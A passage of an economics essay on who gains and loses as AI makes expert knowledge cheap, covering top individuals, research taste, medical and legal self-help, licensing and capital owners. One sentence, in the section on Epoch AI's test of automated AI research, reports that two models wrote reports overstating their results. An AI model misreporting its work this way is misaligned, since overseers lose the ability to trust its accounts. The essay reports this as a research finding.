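The firms in the payroll data are also larger than the national average and have more workers in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by only 2%, which could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a separate summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the government weights its survey. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other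 researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

The price of young recruits' skills can fall even when their pay holds steady. Suppose an insurer used to hire ten graduates a year at $28 an hour and now hires the best eight at the same rate. Average pay is unchanged, but the eight are probably a little abler on average than the ten were, so the same wage now buys more skill. The two graduates it turned away may take jobs that do not use what they studied. Their lower pay would then count towards another occupation and would not appear in data on insurers.

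## Do the most able individuals remain distinct?

On Upwork, freelancers with the strongest profiles lost part of their lead in the kinds of work that ChatGPT can do. Most of them were probably good but not exceptional experts, whereas O'Reilly's argument is about top individuals, whom he expects to stay valuable while other people's expertise gets cheaper.

### Why a small lead can pay so well

Sherwin Rosen (1981) explained in *The Economics of Superstars* why the best people in some fields earn far more than the second best. One reason is that customers often can't make up for lower quality by buying more, since several mediocre operations are no substitute for one by an excellent surgeon. Another is that some people can serve more customers at almost no extra cost, as when a singer makes the same effort for ten listeners as for ten thousand.

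Suppose a lecture by the best maths teacher in a city is worth $50 to each student and a lecture by her closest rival is worth $45. Each can teach 20 students in a classroom, and there are enough students to fill both rooms, so she earns $1,000 and he earns $900. Then both record their lectures, and each recording can reach all 1,000 students in the city. The rival cuts his price towards zero to keep his students, but she can still charge just under $5 and sell to everyone. She now earns nearly $5,000 and he earns nothing, although her lecture is only 11% better than his.

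AI could raise or lower the better lecturer's income. Her income rises if AI lets her reach more people, as it does for the most able people in Ide and Talamàs's model, who direct AI agents. But if several companies sell an AI lecture worth $51 for almost nothing, she is in her rival's position, where being slightly worse greatly reduces her income.

### When AI can reach new answers

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what happens when AI can do more than apply existing knowledge. They distinguish routine workers, who extrapolate from known answers, from geniuses, who work out new ones. Their routine workers include medical residents, paralegals and software developers who use familiar algorithms, so the category covers many people with expertise. Their example of a genius is the mathematician John von Neumann. Asked how far a fly travels as it shuttles between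 two approaching bicycles, he summed the infinite series in his head instead of using the usual shortcut.

In the model, questions lie along a line, and people already know the answer to one of them. The value of answering another question depends on its distance, d, from the known one:

- routine worker: 1 − d/q
- human genius: 1 − ηd²
- AI: 1 − η_AI d²

Here q is the distance beyond which a routine worker's guess is worse than no answer, and η sets how quickly the cost of working out a new answer rises with distance. In the model, AI has its own η, which is never lower than the human one. Suppose q is 0.4, η is 1 for people and 2 for AI, and the most distant questions are at 0.5.

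| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI | Human genius | Human genius's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with only a few geniuses assigns them questions at a distance of about 0.4, because these are just beyond what routine workers can answer. Once AI is plentiful, the manager assigns the geniuses the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest, and leaves the rest to AI. In the short run, routine workers keep their old questions because organisations are slow to change, but in this example AI eventually replaces these workers completely.

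This is close to what O'Reilly expects, except that the genius adds less than she did before AI. She used to add 0.84 by answering a question at 0.4 that would otherwise have gone unanswered. With AI, she adds at most 0.25 over what AI would have done. Agrawal and colleagues do not calculate wages, but an employer who paid her for what she adds would pay about 70% less, so she could remain distinct and still lose most of her scarcity value.

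The human lead also depends entirely on assuming that AI is no more efficient than human geniuses. If AI's eta were lower than theirs, human geniuses would fall further behind as questions became more distant, and would be furthest behind on the most original work.

### What a firm will bid for a person

The model of genius gives each person one kind of ability. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give people and AI several skills each. A firm can rent as many copies of an AI as it wants, so it will pay a person more than the rent of one copy only for what the copies lack. For two skills, its highest bid for a person is

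bid = r + β₁ × (her skill 1 − the AI's) + β₂ × (her skill 2 − the AI's)

where r is the rent of one copy and each β (beta) is the value to the firm of one more point of that skill. A firm bids more than r only if the weighted differences add up to more than zero.

Suppose a software firm runs almost entirely on copies of an AI that scores 8 at coding and 4 at writing, and each copy costs $10 an hour. In one version of the model, a firm's output depends on the harmonic mean of its skills, so its weaker skill holds it back. If the people it might hire work with others as well as the AI does, an extra point of coding is worth about $0.42 an hour to the firm and an extra point of writing about $1.67. The second column below shows the firm's bids for these people, and the third shows its bids after the AI's coding score doubles to 16.

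| Person (coding, writing) | AI scores 8 and 4 | AI scores 16 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Star coder (12, 4) | $11.67 | $9.50 |
| Strong writer (4, 8) | $15.00 | $16.50 |
| Middling at both (4, 3) | $6.67 | $6.50 |

The star coder is worth more than a copy of the AI until the AI codes better than she does. After that, she might still find work at $9.50, but her talent no longer earns a premium. The strong writer codes far worse than the AI, but she becomes more valuable when the AI's coding improves, because writing now limits the firm's output.

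The ability to work with others can matter more than skill at coding or writing. In one simulation by Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, the AI beats everyone at both skills. The human coordinators, who are the worst at both, earn 48% of what a copy of the AI costs, while the specialists earn 39%. Once the AI also coordinates better than any human, the coordinators lose their jobs while the specialists keep theirs. Imas and colleagues describe such results as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

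Outside the model, a person might keep an advantage over AI in four ways. She might do the work better, choose better problems to work on, or be someone others can hold responsible for the result. Buyers might also want a human for its own sake. Accountability and buyers' preference for a human could protect people of average talent as well as the most able, so O'Reilly's argument rests mainly on ability and the choice of problem.

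### Ability, after the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed that every step was valid the day after its release.

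*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right full-scale version of that setting. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested using √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

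In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Both accounts could be right, since Alpöge says he chose the direction and Claude then went further than he could. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but mathematicians do not usually give away credit for the most famous proof in their field, so his account of who did what is fairly credible.

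Nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded with a merely competent number theorist guiding it. If not, Alpöge's ability remains scarce and AI has made it more productive. If so, his ability mattered less than it seems. Other results suggest that AI does not always need a guide of his standing. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, and it is hard to imagine that a leading mathematician spent months on each.

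Alessandro Masullo may also have been close without AI. He has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which other mathematicians had seen months before Alpöge's announcement. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says it is far from ready and has problems. If he can fix them, at least one person will have reached the same result alone, though more slowly.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their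 statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the work. Those are skills of a competent expert, so in this case the AI supplied the part for which mathematicians usually admire top individuals.

By contrast, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper on network algorithms from that month, credits two versions of Astra only with help on some of the proofs and on the writing.

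AI has also caught up with experts at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models and 24 experts on eight open-ended problems typical of research on AI itself, with at least two experts for each problem. Each person or model had to choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The score was how little computing power they needed to match the best expert's result on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, using less than half as much computing power. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 5 months.

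This is strong evidence about ordinary experts and weaker evidence about top individuals, because 24 people were spread over eight problems, or about three for each. The best of three recruits is probably very good but unlikely to be the best researcher in the field.

On tasks like these, where someone else has stated the problem and can score the answer, superior ability may no longer keep the most able people distinct. GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers to 50 easier physics problems support the same conclusion. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that human geniuses are at least as efficient as AI, which was reasonable in September 2025 but may already be false in mathematics.

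### Choosing what to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test covers only design and interpretation, because they chose the problems themselves.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to choosing a problem. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near 50% and one scored below it.

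With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap between the best model and people is unlikely to be chance, but the differences among the models could be. A more serious problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model with better judgment than the experts would score lower whenever it disagreed with them. Still, models that improved greatly at mathematics between August and November did not get better at predicting what experts value.

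Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent something new and useful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to devise a method for training AI that would match a recent human method they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still did not fully match it.

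The comparison set a high bar for the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, while many other researchers had presumably tried ideas that failed. A random human expert with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. But a successful human method is the right standard for a claim about top individuals.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, helps to explain it by dividing knowledge work into producing an output, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it is what anyone wanted. AI has made production easy. In mathematics, Lean makes verification easy too, and Marcus points out that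 the proof also drew on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. Biology and business have nothing comparable, and no program can check whether a question was worth asking.

In the most famous cases, however, choosing the problem took no talent. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and lists of important open problems are codified knowledge, available to anyone with an AI. Alpöge contributed a choice of approach, which is harder to write down. As AI works through the lists, the ability to find good new questions should become scarcer relative to the ability to answer old ones. In Imas and colleagues' terms, the β of finding good questions would rise.

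The evidence for a human advantage is therefore clearer here than it is for ability, but it comes from only two tests of models that companies replace every few months. Predictions about which tasks will be hard for AI have often been wrong. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Someone who can answer for the work

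Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he chaired it from 2013 to early 2017. He was a junior economist there in the 1990s, when he tracked data and drafted memos, reports and speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and later Janet Yellen. He thinks that AI, directed by people like them, could do 95% of that job.

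Furman rejects the reading that this supports O'Reilly, although Stiglitz and Yellen are top individuals by any standard and AI would work under them. He says AI could not replace him as chair because the job consists mostly of meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people, and that he was no smarter as chair than as a junior. Even senior economists with decades of experience are exposed if they mostly write analyses and email them to someone. He also thinks AI threatens mathematicians, some of the cleverest people in universities, more than it threatens people in many other disciplines.

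Accountability helps protect the chair. Members of Congress can question a chair about a forecast and a president can dismiss one, but questioning or dismissing a language model would achieve nothing. The US patent office's rule that applicants must check AI's drafts similarly keeps a person responsible.

The need for accountability keeps a human in the job, but not necessarily the most able one. Congress can question a mediocre chair as easily as a brilliant one. If AI did all the analysis, a president might well prefer a chair who was trustworthy and explained things clearly to the best economist in the country. Ability would then bring less reward. Accountability also preserves few posts, since Furman's version of the Council has about ten people, down from 35.

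Furman's essay is an informed opinion that rests on almost no data. None of the other evidence tests accountability either, because experiments that grade drafts or count solved problems leave out who takes the blame for mistakes. To test this, a researcher could offer clients identical legal advice at two prices, with a lawyer accepting liability only at the higher price. The extra amount clients paid would measure how much they value having someone answer for the advice.

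### Buyers who want a human

By definition, buyers of a commodity do not care who supplied it. Alex Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* argues that as AI makes commodities cheaper, people will spend more on goods and services whose value depends on the person who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, live performance and handmade clothes. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, then hired more baristas after deciding that customers stayed longer when service felt personal.

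Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea with art. They asked people to bid for prints, and varied what they told bidders about AI's part in making them and how many copies existed. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when they thought it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas thinks people see anything an AI makes as reproducible, even if only one copy exists.

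This is evidence that human involvement can add value, but it measures a premium for exclusivity and does not show that buyers pay more for a better artist. An unknown human painter could earn the same premium, which disappears if buyers cannot tell who made the work.

Philip Trammell, whose essay Imas discusses, objected in the comments that a taste for human work may not last. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, but performers still receive almost none of our spending. Trammell thinks this is mostly because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI could speed up such invention, and buyers might then enjoy human work but still spend little on it.

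Michael Wong's *The Skill Content of AI* (2026) argues that AI is limited by its training data rather than by buyers' tastes. Wong says some skills, such as noticing when a student has given up, come only from living through a situation. Records of such moments exist, but he says they do not contain what the teacher sensed, so more computing power cannot supply it. He cites IKEA, whose chatbot came to resolve about 47% of customer enquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote design consultants, who talk with customers about their rooms.

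Wong also built an index of how much 746 American occupations depend on dealing with people. He found that nurses and primary school teachers score much like office clerks and paralegals on a standard measure of exposure to AI, which is based on which tasks language models can speed up. After he adjusts for how much thinking a job requires, a job's score on that measure is nearly unrelated to how much the job depends on personal contact. This suggests that researchers who rely on such measures could overestimate the threat to nurses, but it does not show that AI cannot learn the skills involved.

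Two pieces of evidence weigh against a permanent limit. Wong illustrates the limit with the Boston Consulting Group task that GPT-4 got wrong, but the crucial details of that task were in written notes, which a better model could use. The customer support tool learned some of the best agents' skill with customers from records of their chats and passed it on. If AI can learn part of this skill from text, Wong's assumption that it has no access to such experience is too strong.

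Wong expects the gains to go to teachers, nurses and other workers whose skills millions of people share, so even if he is right, his argument offers little to a brilliant coder or mathematician. Chess is one field where demand for humans does reward the most able. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but audiences still follow those players and sponsors still pay them, because people want to know who the best human is. Someone who needs a translation or a contract review usually wants only the document, so being the best human translator or lawyer would not offer the same protection.

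## Who gains when expert knowledge becomes cheap?

Someone who needs a contract reviewed usually wants only the review, so she seems to benefit clearly when its price collapses. The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that she saves money and also gains power over experts.

Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who became famous in 2020 by promoting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Raoult's first study did not assign the treatment at random, and its final analysis excluded several patients who did badly. A second study had no control group. Few television viewers could have known this, and Raoult answered critics by pointing to his standing as a doctor and scientist. Page calls this "intellectual market power", which an expert has when he wins attention or influence partly because his audience cannot easily check his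 claims or compare them with a rival's. When Page asked ChatGPT whether to take the drug for COVID, it gave him a clear answer in plain English.

When experts know that any listener can check their claims, they have reason to claim less, even to listeners who never check. Page concedes that language models lean left on political questions, so these checks may be harder on some experts than on others. Charlatans can also use AI, which made even wrong recommendations more persuasive in the consulting experiment.

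Raoult's listener can also question the model easily, because she only has to repeat his claim, and the names of the drug and the disease are nearly all the model needs to answer. Someone asking about a headache or a difficult landlord has to work out which facts matter.

### What people did with a chatbot's medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK made medical decisions with and without an LLM. Each participant read about a patient with everyday symptoms, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever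 they would use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| An AI playing the patient, using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people with one. But those without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that a little under half of them named one.

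The models' 94.9% somewhat overstates their accuracy, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and a model can easily list several. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, and they often failed because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the information. Participants then left about half of the good suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

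Doctors deal with the first loss by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first complaint and a question a doctor could answer the "preformulation gap". It cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history alone led doctors to the diagnosis they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients.

Lawyers do the same with their clients. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small test in which eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Their messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, while the other students included 68.1%. The tenant with doubts about her lease would probably leave out some of what her chatbot needs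 to know.

AI can be designed to question patients. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered an assistant built on Google's Gemini to 13,917 Fitbit app users who had real symptoms. Some got a version that let them lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Others got versions that questioned them before suggesting a diagnosis, and these were about 28% more accurate. Doctors who read the same transcripts were less likely than the AI to include the right diagnosis among their five best guesses. But the doctors could not ask questions themselves, and the "right" diagnosis was whatever participants said a clinician had told them. Most of the researchers work at Google.

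This deals with the first loss. Breda and colleagues did not measure what people decided to do afterwards, so the second may remain.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and stronger models have not obviously solved the problem of telling people how urgently they need care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT. The best version got 74% right, and newer versions were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the health tool OpenAI launched in January 2026 underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

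Such tests may exaggerate the danger. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style questions with messages like those patients write, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed part of the measured failure to the exam format. Researchers would have to repeat Bean and colleagues' experiment with late-2026 models that interview users to learn whether the public now gains.

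### More people in court without a lawyer

Cheap expertise appears to have helped more people go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Anand Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Their share grew in areas such as consumer credit, foreclosure and civil rights, where a complaint is mostly a well-organised account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases. An AI-text detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

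Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown Law, points out that the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that household debt rose over the same years. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The response also notes that the share of self-represented people rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, in the aftermath of the financial crisis. Economic hardship could therefore explain much of the recent rise, but not why so many of the complaints now look AI-written.

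Getting to court also does not guarantee winning. According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. *Artificial Access to Justice* reports that complaints flagged as AI-written did not win more often and were more likely to be dismissed. First-time filers wrote a large share of the flagged complaints, so weaker cases may account for some of the difference. According to the Georgetown reply, Shah and Levy's data show that self-represented people now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more.

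Even a low success rate can leave the public better off if the people representing themselves would otherwise never have sued. If 100 of them each pay the $405 federal filing fee, and four win while the rest get nothing, the group comes out ahead when the average win exceeds $10,125, not counting their time. But courts also have limited time. In mid-2025, cases brought by self-represented people generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Judges have to deal with these entries, so everyone else waits longer.

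Their opponents also have AI. The Georgetown reply cites evidence that debt collectors use it to file lawsuits in bulk, and many of those cases succeed because the debtor never responds. Page is more hopeful for consumers in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (2026), which starts with subscriptions that take a minute to buy but a phone call to cancel. He expects AI to help people search, understand what they are buying and defend themselves. It would help less if the company's own AI answered the phone and could keep arguing indefinitely.

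### Workers without elite training

Autor hopes AI could help rebuild the middle class by supporting people's judgment, so that those with some relevant knowledge but no elite degree can do parts of medicine, law and engineering. His model is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a graduate degree who can examine patients, order tests, diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. In the United States, only doctors did much of this work until extra training and new rules opened it to nurses.

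The main difficulty is that pay falls when more people can do the work, as seems to have happened to the inventory clerks. Suppose an hour of diagnosis pays $120 and an hour of ordinary nursing pays $45. If AI lets nurses diagnose after one more year of training, enough of them might do so to lower the rate to $70. Those nurses gain $25 an hour, doctors lose $50, and patients or their insurers pay less. If AI instead lets any nurse diagnose with no further training, nurses keep taking up diagnosis until it pays close to $45, and they gain almost nothing. Autor's argument that AI could rebuild the middle class therefore requires AI to reduce the training needed for expert work without eliminating it.

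Autor has since worked with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on which technologies raise the value of skill. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) sets out their five categories. In a hospital, they might look like this:

| Category | Hospital example | Effect on the value of workers' skill |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Software writes up a doctor's notes | Up or down |
| Capital-augmenting | A scanner's software produces images faster | Up or down |
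| Automating | AI reads scans and nobody else does | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | AI helps nurses do a doctor's diagnosis | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Staff monitor patients at home in ways nobody could before | Up |

Autor's proposal belongs in the fourth row, so by his own later account it could turn out either way. The same tool can also fall into different categories for different workers. The diagnostic assistant levels expertise for the nurse but takes over one of the doctor's tasks.

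It is also unclear whether the nurse will stay involved. Breda and colleagues' AI questioned patients and suggested diagnoses without one. A nurse can still examine a patient, draw blood and notice that he is frightened, but if the AI makes the diagnosis alone, she has no new expert task that could raise her pay. The Hamilton Project paper argues that leading companies see more profit in automating expertise than in creating new tasks.

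The paper therefore recommends nine policies, including public grants for useful tools in health care and education, and taxes that treat hiring and training more like buying software. If a company pays 25 cents of tax on each dollar of wages and 5 cents on each dollar of software, it will choose the software even when it costs up to 19% more before tax. Equal taxes would remove that bias, but companies would still automate whatever AI does more cheaply.

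### What a licence still protects

A chatbot can tell a patient which drug she probably needs but cannot prescribe it. American states differ in how far nurse practitioners may work without a doctor's supervision, so the same nurse with the same AI can do more in some states than in others. Some licences also exclude competent people. Andrew Leigh (2026), in *Transcript*, a radio interview, complains that licensing can stop a worker on Australia's Gold Coast from doing the same job in Tweed Heads, across the state border.

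Licences thus protect part of an expert's income after her knowledge has become cheap. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to loosen licensing rules, because the rules may shut out workers whom AI has made capable. The argument for keeping licences is that laypeople judge advice badly. Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones, and one explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". This justifies requiring a competent person to check the advice, but it does not show that the person must be a doctor.

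Legal liability sets a minimum price for a lawyer's review. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a clause in one of every 500 leases, and each mistake costs the tenant $50,000. A lawyer who accepts responsibility for such mistakes must charge at least $100 a lease to cover them, even if reading the lease costs nothing. A tenant who instead uses a chatbot for a fraction of a cent bears that $100 risk herself. If better AI cuts the error rate to one in 5,000, the minimum falls to $10, and an insurer could sell the guarantee without a lawyer if the law allowed it.

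AI companies have so far shown little wish to take on the risk of expert work. In The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, Anthropic points out that its usage policy treats medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses. In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini argue on moral grounds that people should not hand answerability to machines. Either way, somebody still has to sign the work, so professions may keep their fees for signing while they lose the income from drafting. They will also need fewer people, since one lawyer can sign many more leases than she can write.

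### The owners of the machines

In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, accepts the evidence that AI narrows gaps between workers but thinks inequality could still increase. When AI does a task that a worker used to do, the payment for it goes to whoever owns the AI or the company using it. He cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, which benefits wealthier households. The higher return compounds, so over 30 years $1 million grows to $2.4 million at 3% a year and to $4.3 million at 5%.

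Both things can happen at once, as in an imaginary economy of ten people:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five novices | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Each of four experts | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| One owner | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Expert's pay divided by novice's | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Gini coefficient, nine workers | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gini coefficient, all ten people | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to nearly 1 when one person has all the income. Here the novices are 25% better off, and incomes are more equal among workers but much less equal across the whole economy.

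The result depends on how much the owner gains. If her income had risen only to about $384,000, overall inequality would have stayed the same, and with any smaller rise it would have fallen. The result depends just as much on who owns the machines. If all ten people had shared the extra $300,000 equally, the coefficient would have dropped to 0.24 with the same machines and output. Real economies lie between sole and equal ownership, because many workers own some shares through their pensions. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, also expects AI to widen wealth inequality, although he thinks the transformation may barely show up in the statistics, as Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don’t*.

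Which owners gain is less obvious. Leigh worries about the companies that supply AI. Factories bought their own electrical machinery and offices their own computers, but businesses now rent AI from a few providers, which could become toll roads that every bank and law firm has to use. Scott Timcke's *The Enclosure of the Mind* makes a Marxian version of the argument. He argues that companies used to depend on their analysts and lawyers because they couldn't get the expertise without the people, whereas AI lets them rent expertise without hiring anyone. He writes, "Capital is gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital."

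The top customer support agents earned nothing extra for what the tool learned from their chats. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call this kind of thing "expertise theft" and want laws that give workers more control over how others use what they know. Such a law would be hard to write because a company already owns most of what its employees produce at work, and any one agent's chats add very little to the model.

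The argument that expertise has become a commodity counts against the toll-road worry. Sellers of commodities usually earn thin margins, and a fraction of a cent per contract is a very small toll. When an AI does a physicist's $400 calculation for $2.33, nearly all the saving goes to the buyer, or to the buyer's customers if competition forces prices down. Timcke responds that today's prices are misleading because the leading AI companies are losing enormous sums. He compares them with railways and telephone networks, which attracted users with low prices and made their money once people depended on them. He may be right, but only if customers cannot easily switch, and so far they can choose among several American suppliers and cheaper Chinese ones. His account would look more likely than the commodity argument only if prices for work of a given quality stopped falling.

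For now, the clearest winners among owners are probably those whose companies face little competition and used to spend a lot on expertise. A law firm that must pass its savings on to clients gains much less than a dominant insurer that can keep them.

### Countries that sell services

Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens service exports from countries such as India and the Philippines, where most of those support agents worked.

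That business depends on a difference in wages. Suppose a support chat costs an American company $15 with a worker in Ohio and $4 with a worker in Manila. An AI that only advises workers could let the company send a wider range of work to Manila, because it helps less experienced people handle harder questions. In Argentina, people with less schooling who had AI wrote better answers than people with more schooling who did not, which suggests that companies could send more skilled work abroad as well. But if an AI working alone handles the chat for 50 cents, the company has no reason to hire in either place.

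People in poorer countries would still benefit from cheap expertise as patients, tenants and business owners, perhaps more than anyone else, because they have the fewest doctors and lawyers. But GPT-4's advice harmed weaker businesses in the Kenyan experiment, so this benefit is not guaranteed, though a better adviser might do less damage. Free advice would also not make up for wages lost if call-centre jobs disappeared.

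Many countries have escaped poverty since the Second World War by growing through labour-intensive exports. Rafael Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, thinks this would probably stop working if AI became powerful enough to drive growth in rich countries. Proenca advises poor countries to do everything they can to help their own companies acquire AI-enhanced machines, rather than rely on buying shares in foreign AI companies or on money sent home by workers abroad. But Proenca expects capital to flow towards rich countries just as exporting gets harder, so the countries that most need the machines would struggle to pay for them.
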